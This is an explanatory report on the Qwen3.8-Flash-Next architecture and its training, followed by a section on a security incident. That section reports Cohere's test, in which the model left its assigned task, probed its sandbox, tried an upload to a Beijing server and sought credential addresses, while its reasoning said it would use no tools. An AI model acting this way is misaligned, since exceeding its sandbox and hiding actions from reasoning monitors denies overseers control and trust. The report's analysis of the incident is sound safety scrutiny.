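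## August 2026: the new attention design, published with a smaller open model

Two weeks after releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much smaller model with a new architecture. The Qwen team released it on 26 August 2026 so that developers could prepare for the Qwen4 family, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). The model has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of which are active for any one token, and another 51 billion in lookup tables. Unlike the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, it accepts images.

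The team also published a paper, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which is the best public account of how Qwen4-Max processes long inputs. According to Park's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, Alibaba said in November that Qwen4-Max has the same two kinds of layer in the same proportion, but gave far less detail. The paper's settings and scores are for the smaller model, and Alibaba may have chosen different settings for Qwen4-Max.

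Flash-Next performed well for its size. Its base model beat that of Qwen3.7-Plus, which has 397 billion parameters, on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed it by at most 2.6 points on the other six. Flash-Next has about a third as many active parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about a third as much text, so its training took roughly a ninth of the computation. The finished model scored 58.7 on DeepSWE 1.1 and 55.7 on JobBench, according to Alibaba's model card, which Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* reproduces. Both scores are about two points above those of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 19 times as many parameters. These results can't be attributed to the new attention design alone, because Alibaba also changed other parts of the architecture and the training method.

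### Why long inputs are expensive

In an ordinary attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It then scores every token so far by comparing that token's key with the current token's query, in the same way that a router scores experts. The layer outputs an average of all the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. In "The contract ends in March unless the tenant renews it", for example, the query of "it" might match the key of "contract", so the value of "contract" dominates the average.

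The first token needs one comparison (with itself), the second needs two, and so on. A text of n tokens therefore needs

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 comparisons.

That is about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a text of a million tokens, a millionfold increase. The experts process each token separately, so their work grows only a thousandfold.

Long inputs also take up memory. A hosted model first reads the prompt, many tokens at once, in a phase called prefill, then writes the answer in a phase called decode. The service stores the text's keys and values in a KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. According to the settings on the model card, an attention layer in Flash-Next stores 1,024 numbers per token. If all 48 layers did this, at two bytes per number, the cache for a single conversation of one million tokens would take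 up about 98 gigabytes, and the chips would have to read all of it at every decode step.

### Gated DeltaNet: a memory of fixed size

Three of every four layers in Flash-Next avoid this growth by using Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which compresses everything read so far into a memory of fixed size. With 36 GDN layers and 12 attention layers, the cache for a million tokens shrinks to about 25 gigabytes. The memory of one GDN layer holds about 786,000 numbers, as many as an attention layer stores for 768 tokens.

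*Gated Delta Networks* introduced GDN in 2024, and Alibaba had used it before Qwen4-Max. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* describes an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2025 that combined GDN with ordinary attention in a three-to-one ratio. Qwen3.5 had roughly the same ratio, according to the Hugging Face article *Qwen3.5*, and so did Qwen3.8-Max. Deutscher lists GDN and Qwen Sparse Attention as the two customizations in Qwen4-Max's attention, but only Qwen Sparse Attention distinguishes the model from its predecessor.

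GDN improves on an older method called linear attention, in which the memory is a grid of numbers and the layer adds every new pair of key and value to it. Nothing ever leaves the grid, as Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, point out, so old and new information pile up on top of each other. A GDN layer instead updates its memory in three steps:

1. Decay the memory: S′ = α Sₜ₋₁
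2. Compare the new value with the stored one: e = v − S′ᵀk
3. Write part of the difference: Sₜ = S′ + β k eᵀ

Here Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before the current token and Sₜ the memory after it, while k and v are the token's key and value. The product S′ᵀk is the value that the memory currently returns for that key. The model computes α and β, two numbers between 0 and 1, from the token itself. Put together, the steps give the update equation

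Sₜ = α (I − β k kᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + β k vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. To read from the memory, the layer uses the token's query q in place of a key and computes Sₜᵀq.

In a small example, each key has two entries and each value has one. The memory is (10, 4), so the key (1, 0) returns 10 and the key (0, 1) returns 4. The next token has the key (1, 0) and the value 6, and the model sets α to 0.9 and β to 0.5.

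1. After decay, the memory is 0.9 × (10, 4) = (9, 3.6).
2. The stored value for this key is now 9, so the difference is 6 − 9 = −3.
3. The layer adds half of that under the key, which gives (9 − 1.5, 3.6) = (7.5, 3.6).

If β were close to 1, the new value would replace the old one almost completely. Linear attention would have added 6 to 10 and returned 16, which is further from the new value than the old value was.

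Decay weakens everything in the memory at once. With α at 0.99, about 37% of a stored value is left after 100 tokens, and with α at 0.9999 it takes 10,000 tokens to fade as far. The third step changes only what the memory returns for keys similar to the current one. This is useful when, for instance, a program gives a variable a new value, because the old value should disappear while everything else stays.

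However, writing to a fixed-size memory can change what it already stores. Suppose the next token has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both of the earlier keys. The memory returns 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 7.38. If the token's value is 5.38, and the layer writes the full difference of −2 without any decay, the memory becomes (7.5 − 1.2, 3.6 − 1.6) = (6.3, 2.0). The new key now correctly returns 5.38, but the key (1, 0) returns 6.3 instead of 7.5, although the text contained nothing new about it. Keys in Flash-Next's GDN layers have 128 entries, so each of the 48 memories in a layer can hold at most 128 keys that do not overlap at all. A long document contains many more details than that, so the memories will store some of them inaccurately.

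Hatamizadeh and colleagues also criticise GDN for using one number, β, to control both how much of the old value a layer erases and how much of the new one it writes. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, they got better overall results using a separate control for each than with GDN and several related designs. Flash-Next still uses a single β for both.

Each GDN update depends on the one before. To make use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once, training software cuts the text into chunks, does the work within each chunk in parallel, and passes the memory on only from one chunk to the next.

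### Does replacing attention make the model worse?

Alibaba compared three models that each had 28 layers and 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The first used full attention in every layer. The other two kept it in every fourth layer and filled the rest with either GDN or sliding-window attention, which lets each token see only a window of 128 tokens. The team trained each model on 400 billion tokens with a context of 4,000 tokens, and then on 80 billion with a context of 32,000. These are some of the results:

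| Benchmark | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | GDN hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The GDN hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except EvalPlus, a surprisingly good result for a model with much less direct access to earlier text. But the benchmarks consist of short tasks, so the results are evidence that GDN doesn't harm general ability, but they don't show that it can handle long documents. The researchers also caution that the comparison doesn't isolate which component caused each improvement. All three models were small and trained on little text by current standards.

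The team considers the remaining attention layers particularly important for long texts, because these layers can look up an exact word or number that GDN has blurred. It also kept the position information in those layers after an experiment. Models without this information did about as well in pretraining, but after later training they much more often failed to stop writing.

### Qwen Sparse Attention: choosing what to read

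With ordinary attention, the remaining quarter of the layers would still compare every token with all earlier ones. To avoid this, Flash-Next uses Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) in those layers. A small component called the indexer selects the most relevant blocks of context, and the layers then read only those blocks.

The indexer has keys and queries of its own, with 128 numbers each. It groups the text into blocks of four tokens and averages the four keys in each block. For the current token it computes four queries and gives each block b the score

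max(0, q₁·k_b) + max(0, q₂·k_b) + max(0, q₃·k_b) + max(0, q₄·k_b),

where k_b is the averaged key and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If the four products are 3, −1, 0.5 and −2, for example, the block scores 3.5. Replacing negative products with zero prevents a mismatch on one query from cancelling out a match on another.

The indexer keeps up to 512 blocks with the highest scores. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks and up to three tokens at the end of the text that do not yet fill a block. The indexer uses the averages only to choose blocks. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) explains that the attention itself uses each token's original key and value, so a name or a figure in a selected block is available exactly as the layer stored it.

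When Flash-Next processes the last token of a million-token input, the indexer scores 250,000 blocks of four tokens each and keeps 512 of them. The layer therefore reads 2,048 tokens, about 0.2% of the input. The service must still store the keys and values of all million tokens, because the layer may select different blocks for the next token. QSA reduces calculation and reading, but the memory savings come from the GDN layers.

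By a rough estimate from the model card's settings, ordinary attention would take about 12.3 billion multiplications in each layer for this one token. QSA takes about 128 million to score the blocks and 25 million to read the selected tokens, or about one eightieth as many in total. Most of the remaining calculation is in the indexer, which still compares each token with everything before it. Its work grows with the square of the input's length, as in ordinary attention, but it makes a quarter as many comparisons, and each takes less calculation.

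QSA resembles a DeepSeek method that also uses an indexer but scores every token individually. Raschka, in *Qwen Sparse Attention*, describes QSA's index as coarser. If only one token in a four-token block matters, the other three still take up space in the selection. Averaging the block can also obscure a relevant token.

The Qwen team tested how the coarser index affects accuracy, using models with 35 billion parameters and inputs of up to a million tokens. With blocks of four, QSA matched the accuracy of full attention and cut the estimated indexing time to a quarter. The team also tried letting two neighbouring attention layers share one selection of individual tokens, but this only halved the indexing time and was less accurate than full attention. In a hybrid model, three GDN layers separate each attention layer from the next, so the two layers may need to draw on quite different parts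 of the text.

### Training the indexer

Alibaba pretrained Flash-Next with ordinary attention in every fourth layer and switched those layers to QSA in two stages near the end.

In the first stage the team trained only the indexer, on about 2 billion tokens, to predict how ordinary attention would be distributed. Ordinary attention gives a share to each token, but the indexer scores whole blocks, so the team used the largest share in each block as the target. Suppose four tokens in one block get shares of 0.50, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and those in another get 0.15, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.08. The averages, 0.135 and 0.115, are nearly the same, but the largest share in the first block is more than three times the largest in the second. Training on the largest share therefore teaches the indexer to find a block with a single crucial token.

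Switching to QSA straight after this stage caused a clear drop in accuracy, so in the second stage the team trained the whole model together with the indexer on about 200 billion more tokens. This let the other parts adapt to using only the selected text. By the end, the model predicted text almost exactly as well as a version with full attention. Training sequences in both stages were 256K (262,144) tokens long.

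The QSA version also averaged 76.8 on eight general benchmarks, compared with 75.9 for full attention. This small gain probably has more to do with chance or differences in training than with better selection, because many benchmark questions are short. When a prompt and answer together have no more than 2,048 tokens, all the blocks fit within the limit and QSA attends to every token, just like full attention.

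### How much faster is it?

At a million tokens, QSA was 7.6 times as fast as ordinary attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode. These gains are much smaller than the eightyfold reduction in multiplications, probably because chips also need time to rank the scores and fetch data scattered across memory. QSA only became faster at about 64,000 tokens, so a user with a ten-page document would notice no difference.

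Both figures are for the attention module only. The model also runs its experts and GDN layers, which QSA does not speed up. If attention took half of the prefill time, for instance, making it 7.6 times as fast would make prefill about 1.8 times as fast overall.

NVIDIA cites a larger gain for the complete model. In a test with million-token inputs, Flash-Next processed prompts at 8.6 times the rate of Qwen3.7-Plus. But Qwen3.7-Plus has almost three times as many active parameters, so much of the gain may come from Flash-Next's smaller size. The service had also processed 90% of each prompt beforehand and could reuse the results. That is realistic for an agent that repeatedly sends the same growing conversation, but not for someone who uploads a new archive of documents.

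Alibaba also cut the indexer's work during decoding. Flash-Next has a small extra module that guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks the guesses in one pass. Running the indexer for every guess would be slow at long lengths, so the module reuses one selection of blocks for the whole series. This did not make the guesses worse, as the main model accepted an average of 4.07 tokens per pass with QSA and 4.06 with full attention.

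### What a million-token window is worth

Alibaba used two benchmarks to test performance on long inputs. RULER consists of artificial tasks, such as finding a few facts hidden in a long text. MRCR uses a long conversation in which the user has made several nearly identical requests, such as asking repeatedly for a poem on the same subject. The model must reproduce one of the poems, such as the fourth, and its score depends on how closely its reply matches the original. Alibaba used the version with eight such items, or "needles".

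| Test and length in tokens | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 128K–256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER, 256K–512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER, 512K–1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Flash-Next still scores 93.00 on RULER beyond 512K tokens, but only 26.44 on MRCR at a million. A model that recalled all eight poems perfectly but guessed which one the user wanted would be right 12.5% of the time and would get some credit for partial matches, so 26.44 is not far above guessing. Flash-Next could probably find the only clause about parking in a million tokens of contracts, but it could not be trusted to say what the fourth of eight similar drafts of that clause contained.

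QSA is probably not the cause of this weakness, since full attention does even worse at the same lengths. The MRCR score drops sharply between 256K and 512K tokens, just beyond the model's native window of 262,144 tokens. To process longer texts, users have to turn on YaRN, which rescales token position numbers to fit the range used in training. The model card recommends using YaRN only when necessary, because in common software it can worsen results on shorter texts.

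It is less clear why QSA does better than full attention beyond 512K. One possible reason is that full attention spreads a little weight over hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens, while QSA leaves out nearly all of them.

These scores may not hold for Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba may have trained it on longer texts or allowed its indexer to select more blocks.

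## August 2026: wider residual paths, lookup tables and stable training

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the paper that introduced QSA, also describes new residual connections, which carry results from layer to layer, and new embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. Park reports that Alibaba redesigned both for Qwen4-Max too. The measurements again come from Flash-Next and smaller test models.

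### What a residual connection does

Each layer of Flash-Next has two blocks, one with GDN or attention and one with the experts. A block doesn't replace a token's list of numbers. It computes a second list, which the model adds to the first:

new list = old list + output of the block

This addition is called the residual connection, and the running total is called the residual stream. If a block has nothing useful to add, it can output numbers close to zero, and the old list passes through almost unchanged. The additions also help training. To adjust an early layer, the software has to work out how a small change there would affect the final prediction. It calculates this backward from the last layer, and without the direct path that the additions provide, the signal tends to fade over dozens of layers.

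The drawback is that every block adds to the same list. Before a block reads the list, the model normalizes it, scaling it to a standard size. Suppose 96 blocks, two in each of Flash-Next's 48 layers, add contributions of equal length in unrelated directions. The total is √96 ≈ 9.8 times as long as a single contribution, so each one shrinks to about a tenth of the normalized list's length. The first layer's contribution may then be hard for a late block to pick out. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, in which the inputs of neighbouring layers in a deep model can become so similar that extra layers contribute little.

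### Hyper-Connections and mHC

Zhu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, split the residual stream into several parallel branches. The model learns how much of each branch a block should read, how much of the block's output to add to each branch, and how to mix the branches with one another. If R is the stack of branches, x the block's input and y its output, then

x = A R

R′ = B R + C y

A and C hold one number per branch, and B is a square grid of mixing weights. In tests with a model of about a billion parameters, ordinary residual connections averaged 62.5 on a set of benchmarks. Hyper-Connections averaged 62.3 with one branch, 63.8 with four and 62.8 with eight. The gain therefore came from having several branches, and four were enough.

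Mixing can make training unstable. If each mixing step made the signal 10% stronger, 96 steps would make it about 9,400 times as strong (1.1⁹⁶). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training with Hyper-Connections often became unstable when many layers were stacked.

*mHC* (Xie, 2025) proposed a remedy called Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections. It allows no negative mixing weights and makes every row and column of the grid add up to one. Each new branch is then a weighted average of the old ones, and this kind of averaging can't amplify the signal (*cmHC*, 2026). To meet the constraint, DeepSeek's software rescales the columns and rows of each grid in turn, 20 times. DeepSeek used mHC in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so the method works at large scale.

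### Gated Residual: more control over reading

Alibaba's design, Gated Residual (GR), has four branches and no mixing. Before each block, GR normalizes every branch separately. It then computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for every entry in every branch and forms the block's input:

x = ¼ (G₁ ⊙ R̂₁ + G₂ ⊙ R̂₂ + G₃ ⊙ R̂₃ + G₄ ⊙ R̂₄)

R̂₁ is the first branch after normalization, G₁ is its list of gates, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Once the block has computed its output y, GR adds it to each branch i:

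Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + sᵢ y

The write weight sᵢ is a single number between 0 and 2. GR computes the gates and the write weights from all four branches, so both differ from token to token.

For example, if the normalized values of one entry in each branch are 2.0, 0.4, −1.0 and 0.8, and the gates are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, the block receives (1.8 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.525. If it outputs 0.6 and the write weights are 0.1, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, GR adds 0.06, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the branches. The first branch contributes most to the input but hardly changes, so later blocks can read the same information again.

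Flash-Next has four branches of 2,560 entries each, so each read uses 10,240 gates, while each write uses only four weights. Alibaba chose this imbalance after finding that finer control helped with reading but did almost nothing for writing. To compute the gates, GR compresses the four branches to 320 numbers and expands them again. This takes 2 × 320 × 10,240 ≈ 6.6 million parameters per block, or about 0.63 billion for all 96 blocks. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4* gives a similar figure. These parameters are a small part of the whole model but equivalent to about a tenth of the active parameters.

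Alibaba compared the designs in models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 560 billion tokens. The table gives each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text.

| Residual design | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
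| Ordinary, one stream | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| mHC, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| mHC, weights computed for each token | 1.594 | 54.47 |
| GR | 1.590 | 54.66 |

The fall from 1.617 to 1.590 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 19.8% to 20.4%. The average benchmark score rose by almost four points despite this seemingly tiny change.

GR's 0.19-point lead over the better version of mHC is too small to mean much. GR's main advantages are efficiency and stability. Because it leaves out the mixing step, the chips make one fewer pass through all four branches at every block, and there is no grid to constrain.

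Alibaba also tested Attention Residual, a method from Moonshot's Kimi team in which each block uses attention to select from the outputs of all earlier blocks. In a 28-layer model, it had the same loss as GR, 1.762. Adding a gate like GR's lowered the loss to 1.758. A version that uses fewer resources by merging groups of earlier outputs did worse than GR, with or without the gate.

### What the branches carry

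Without mixing, each branch is a plain sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can calculate where a block's input came from. Alibaba did this for a 20-layer model with GR and an otherwise identical one without it.

The first layer's GDN block supplied 2.0% of the input to an attention block fifteen layers later in the ordinary model, but 13.8% in the GR model. An equal split among the 30 earlier blocks would have given it about 3%. The branch responsible for the increase receives most of its content in the first layer and changes little afterwards, so early information remains available throughout the model.

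This division of labour emerged during training without being assigned. In each of five GR checkpoints (saved states of a model), exactly one branch carried information over long distances, typically 10.9 layers, against 3.4 to 3.9 for the others. The average distance over all paths barely changed, because GR strengthened links between neighbouring layers and a few long links, but weakened those in between. The strengthened long links fed mainly into attention blocks, perhaps because these blocks can use details that the GDN layers have compressed away.

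### N-gram embedding: looking up short phrases

A language model first looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector, called the token's embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs, so the model has to work out the meaning of a phrase in later layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the model represented only the country in its first layers and identified the princess in the sixth.

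An n-gram embedding gives the model a learned vector for a short run of tokens. Flash-Next uses runs of two and three tokens. Its vocabulary of 248,320 tokens allows about 62 billion pairs and 15 quadrillion triples, too many for each to have its own entry. SemiAnalysis lists 20 million entries for Flash-Next. Each entry holds 2,560 numbers, which accounts for the 51 billion parameters in the model's tables.

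To fit so many phrases into the table, the model uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns a run of tokens into a row number. Suppose that "York" is token 42, "City" is token 8, and the table has 101 rows. One rule might multiply the first number by 3 and the second by 5, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 101:

3 × 42 + 5 × 8 = 166, which leaves 65.

The pair therefore uses row 65. Tokens 20 and 1 also lead to row 65, since 3 × 20 + 5 × 1 = 65. A second rule, with the multipliers 7 and 11, gives "York City" row 79 and the other pair row 50. Using several rules makes it unlikely that two phrases will share all their rows.

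Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, follows a lookup for "New York City" in Qwen4-35B-A3B, the small Qwen4 model that Alibaba released in December:

1. At "City", the model takes the last two tokens, "York City", and the last three, "New York City".
2. It hashes each group in eight ways, which gives 16 row numbers.
3. It fetches the 16 rows, each with 128 numbers, and joins them into a vector of 2,048 numbers.
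4. It passes this vector to the second layer.

The vector does not always suit the context. "Hot dog" usually means a sausage, but in a text about pets and summer heat it may mean a dog. Alibaba therefore adopted a gate from Cheng and colleagues. The model computes a key k and a value v from the fetched vector and compares the key with the token's current list of numbers, h:

α = σ(h·k / √d)

The model then adds α v to the residual stream. It normalizes h and k before comparing them, and d is the number of entries in each. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, a good match, with a score of 2, gives a gate of 0.88, and a poor match, with a score of −2, gives 0.12. The gate has limited context in the second layer because the token has passed through just one layer by then.

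### Why the table can stay in ordinary memory

Qwen4-35B-A3B's table takes up 41 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but the model reads only about 4 kilobytes of it for each token. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the software can calculate them before the model runs. LMSYS describes how a server fetches the vectors from ordinary memory in advance, so the table does not occupy scarce memory on the AI chips. Experts are harder to fetch in advance because the router chooses them from results that the model has only just computed.

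Outside researchers used Flash-Next this way in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), keeping a compressed table of about 51 gigabytes, 41% of the model's total size, in ordinary memory. Cheng and colleagues tested a larger table with 100 billion parameters and found that keeping it off the chips slowed the model by less than 3%.

The rows of the n-gram table are learned weights, not saved calculations. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the model, and they don't change when people use the model, unlike the KV cache, which saves results from a particular conversation. The model still runs all its layers after the lookup. Clubic's *Qwen4-Max* (2026) correctly calls the table in the larger model a table of numerical representations.

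### Do the tables make the model better?

Alibaba tested this in two ways. It first kept the total parameter count constant and replaced some experts with a table. Then it kept all the experts and added tables of increasing size. The averages below cover nine benchmarks and are calculated from the paper's scores. The two sets of models are not comparable with each other.

| Change | Loss | Average score |
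|---|---|---|
| **Table replaces experts** | | |
| No table | 1.202 | 58.50 |
| 10% of parameters in table | 1.200 | 58.07 |
| 25% of parameters in table | 1.197 | 58.22 |
| 50% of parameters in table | 1.201 | 57.95 |
| **Table added to the model** | | |
| No table | 1.585 | 50.15 |
| 5 million entries | 1.553 | 53.33 |
| 12.5 million entries | 1.541 | 53.57 |
| 25 million entries | 1.534 | 53.52 |
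| 50 million entries | 1.526 | 53.30 |

Replacing experts with a lookup table brought no clear benefit. The loss was lowest when the table held a quarter of the parameters, but the model without a table had the highest average score. Adding a table without removing experts raised the average by more than three points, and nearly all of that gain came with the first 5 million entries. With larger tables, scores on two Chinese benchmarks kept rising while mathematics scores declined. Flash-Next's table has 20 million entries, which is within the range where the average had levelled off.

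DeepSeek reached a more favourable conclusion with Engram, the lookup table that Cheng and colleagues designed. It compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. One had 72 experts to choose from in each layer, and the other had 55 experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The table raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.4 to 60.4, and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from 50.9 to 55.9.

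Longer training may explain part of the disagreement. Alibaba trained its test models on 300 tokens per active parameter, while DeepSeek used about 69. With longer training, experts might learn many of the phrases that a table makes available early, so a table would help most in a briefly trained model. Neither team tested this, and their models also differed in data and architecture.

Alibaba also simplified the design. DeepSeek put tables in the second and fifteenth layers, but Alibaba found that one table in the second layer worked as well as splitting the same number of parameters between two layers. DeepSeek also merges variants of a word, such as "Apple" and "apple", before hashing. Alibaba tried this and saw no consistent improvement.

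### Muon and larger training steps

During training, an optimizer decides how to change the weights after each batch of text. It starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss fastest. AdamW, a standard optimizer, scales the change for each weight separately. Muon, which Alibaba used for most of Flash-Next's large weight grids, treats each grid as a whole:

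M′ = μ M + gradient

new weights = old weights − η × orthogonalized M′

M is a running total of past gradients, μ determines how quickly old ones fade, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Orthogonalizing makes the change about equally strong in every independent direction. If M′ has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, both end up near 1. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) explains that this helps a model also learn from rare directions, which a few dominant ones would otherwise overwhelm.

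Muon needs extra computation for this step, but *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW with about half the training computation. Muon does not suit every part of a model, so Alibaba used AdamW for the token embeddings and GR's gates. It also used AdamW for the router, after finding that Muon destabilized it early in training.

The new architecture and optimizer also let Alibaba train with larger batches and a higher learning rate. In a test model with 156 billion parameters, it raised the batch size from 4.2 to 8.4 million tokens and made the learning rate 2.6 times as high. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 56.41 to 60.55 with the same amount of text. In another test, starting with small batches and gradually enlarging them, as many developers do, took 18.8% more steps and did not lower the final loss. Alibaba therefore trained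 Flash-Next with full-sized batches from the beginning.

### The stress tests

Larger steps can cause spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that may force training to restart from an earlier checkpoint. Such problems often appear only in very large, expensive runs. To provoke them in a 25-billion-parameter model, Alibaba held the learning rate at several times its best value. It counted a spike whenever the loss was more than 0.1 above its recent median.

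At four times the best learning rate, the older Qwen3.5 architecture with AdamW had 183 spikes per 10,000 steps, while Muon and GR together had none. On 213 of 19,932 steps, the older run's gradients also exceeded the limit above which the software cuts them back. The paper calls this continuous, although it is only about 1% of the steps. Neither Muon run, with or without GR, reached the limit, so much of the improvement is due to Muon.

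In a separate test using AdamW at three times the best learning rate, adding only a gate like GR's cut spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), an earlier paper by members of the Qwen team, offers an explanation. A model sometimes needs to shrink the numbers that a block receives. Without a gate, it can do this by making one number very large, because normalization divides the whole list by its typical size. Normalizing (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves it unchanged, but normalizing (1, 1, 1, 10) shrinks each 1 to about 0.2. Training becomes fragile when it depends on such outliers, and a gate can avoid them by multiplying the numbers by 0.2 directly.

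The full training run of Flash-Next had no loss spikes, according to the paper. This is good evidence that the method works for a model of 125 billion parameters, but Qwen4-Max is about 19 times as large.

### A ninth of the computation

Flash-Next's base model roughly matched the Qwen3.7-Plus base model with about a ninth of the training computation. It led by as much as 3.9 points, on multilingual mathematics problems, and trailed by at most 2.6 points, on programming in several languages.

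The figure of a ninth leaves out the many experiments that led to the design. Better training data may also account for part of the saving. A comparison of three models over the first 276 billion tokens gives a clearer idea of what the new design contributed, because all three used the same data in the same order, the same learning rates and Muon. Adding GR to the older architecture lowered the loss by 0.026, and the full Flash-Next design, including the n-gram table, lowered it by another 0.032.

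### When a lower loss misleads

Alibaba's experiments give reasons not to rely on loss when comparing designs, although developers like it because it takes little compute to measure and is less noisy than benchmark scores. In the n-gram tests, the loss kept falling after the average score had stopped rising. In the residual tests, computing mHC's weights separately for each token lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the average score by 1.98 points.

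Checking benchmarks as well as loss can still miss a problem. In trained GR models, two of the four branches usually received most of what each block wrote. Alibaba therefore tried letting each block read only the two branches with the highest gates, to reduce the data the chips had to move. (The paper also calls these "sparse writes", but the restriction it describes is on reading.) Loss and benchmark scores after pretraining hardly changed, but quality was clearly worse after later training, so Alibaba abandoned the idea. It stored the branches at 8-bit precision instead, which halved the data with almost no loss of quality.

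The paper does not give figures for the damage from sparse reads. The episode is a reason for caution about the paper's other comparisons, because most of them, including the one between GR and mHC, measure models before later training.

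## October and November 2026: security concerns and the removal of cyberattack training data

On 26 October 2026, three weeks before the launch of Qwen4-Max, Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. Flash-Next is the open model that introduced much of Qwen4-Max's architecture. Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Alibaba, sells its own AI models to businesses and governments.

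### What happened in Cohere's test

Cohere was running CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model worked in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no internet connection.

According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), instead of writing the rule, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage area in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The sandbox blocked the attempt. Even with an open connection, the server would have received only placeholder text.

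Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: Upload-Versuch nach Peking* (2026) cites The Register's finding that the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. According to 林 (2026), in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was most disturbed that the reasoning gave no sign of the attempt, so monitoring the reasoning would not have prevented it. Software that supervises an agent therefore has to check each command before it runs, whatever the reasoning contains.

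The headline of Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) overstates the evidence. A mismatch between reasoning and action could indicate concealment, but a model that has lost track of its task could also produce one, and the imaginary conversation suggests the second explanation.

### How often does it happen?

Cohere put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. A service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could therefore see up to 100 such attempts:

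10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100.

The true number could be higher than this "up to" figure, because Cohere published only one trace, or record of a run, in which the model attempted the upload. If Cohere saw one attempt in exactly 100,000 calls, for example, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000, and the same service could see about 3 to 560 attempts a week. The rate may also vary with the kind of work.

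When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is weak evidence that the first run was a fluke, since a rare behaviour would usually not recur in a single repeat, whatever its cause.

### What the replays measured

To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of one of the model's own commands and let it write the rest, a technique called prefilling. Cohere repeated this hundreds of times at each step. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model used an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to obtain credentials, but acknowledged that it did not prove intent and that the sandbox had no real keys to return.

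Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

Most of this increase has an ordinary explanation, because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from. If both percentages refer to all completions, watchlisted hosts' share of the addresses doubled after the change, from 12.5% (0.5/4) to 25% (23/92), while the number of addresses of any kind rose 23-fold. The experiment also involved downloads, whereas the original incident was an upload.

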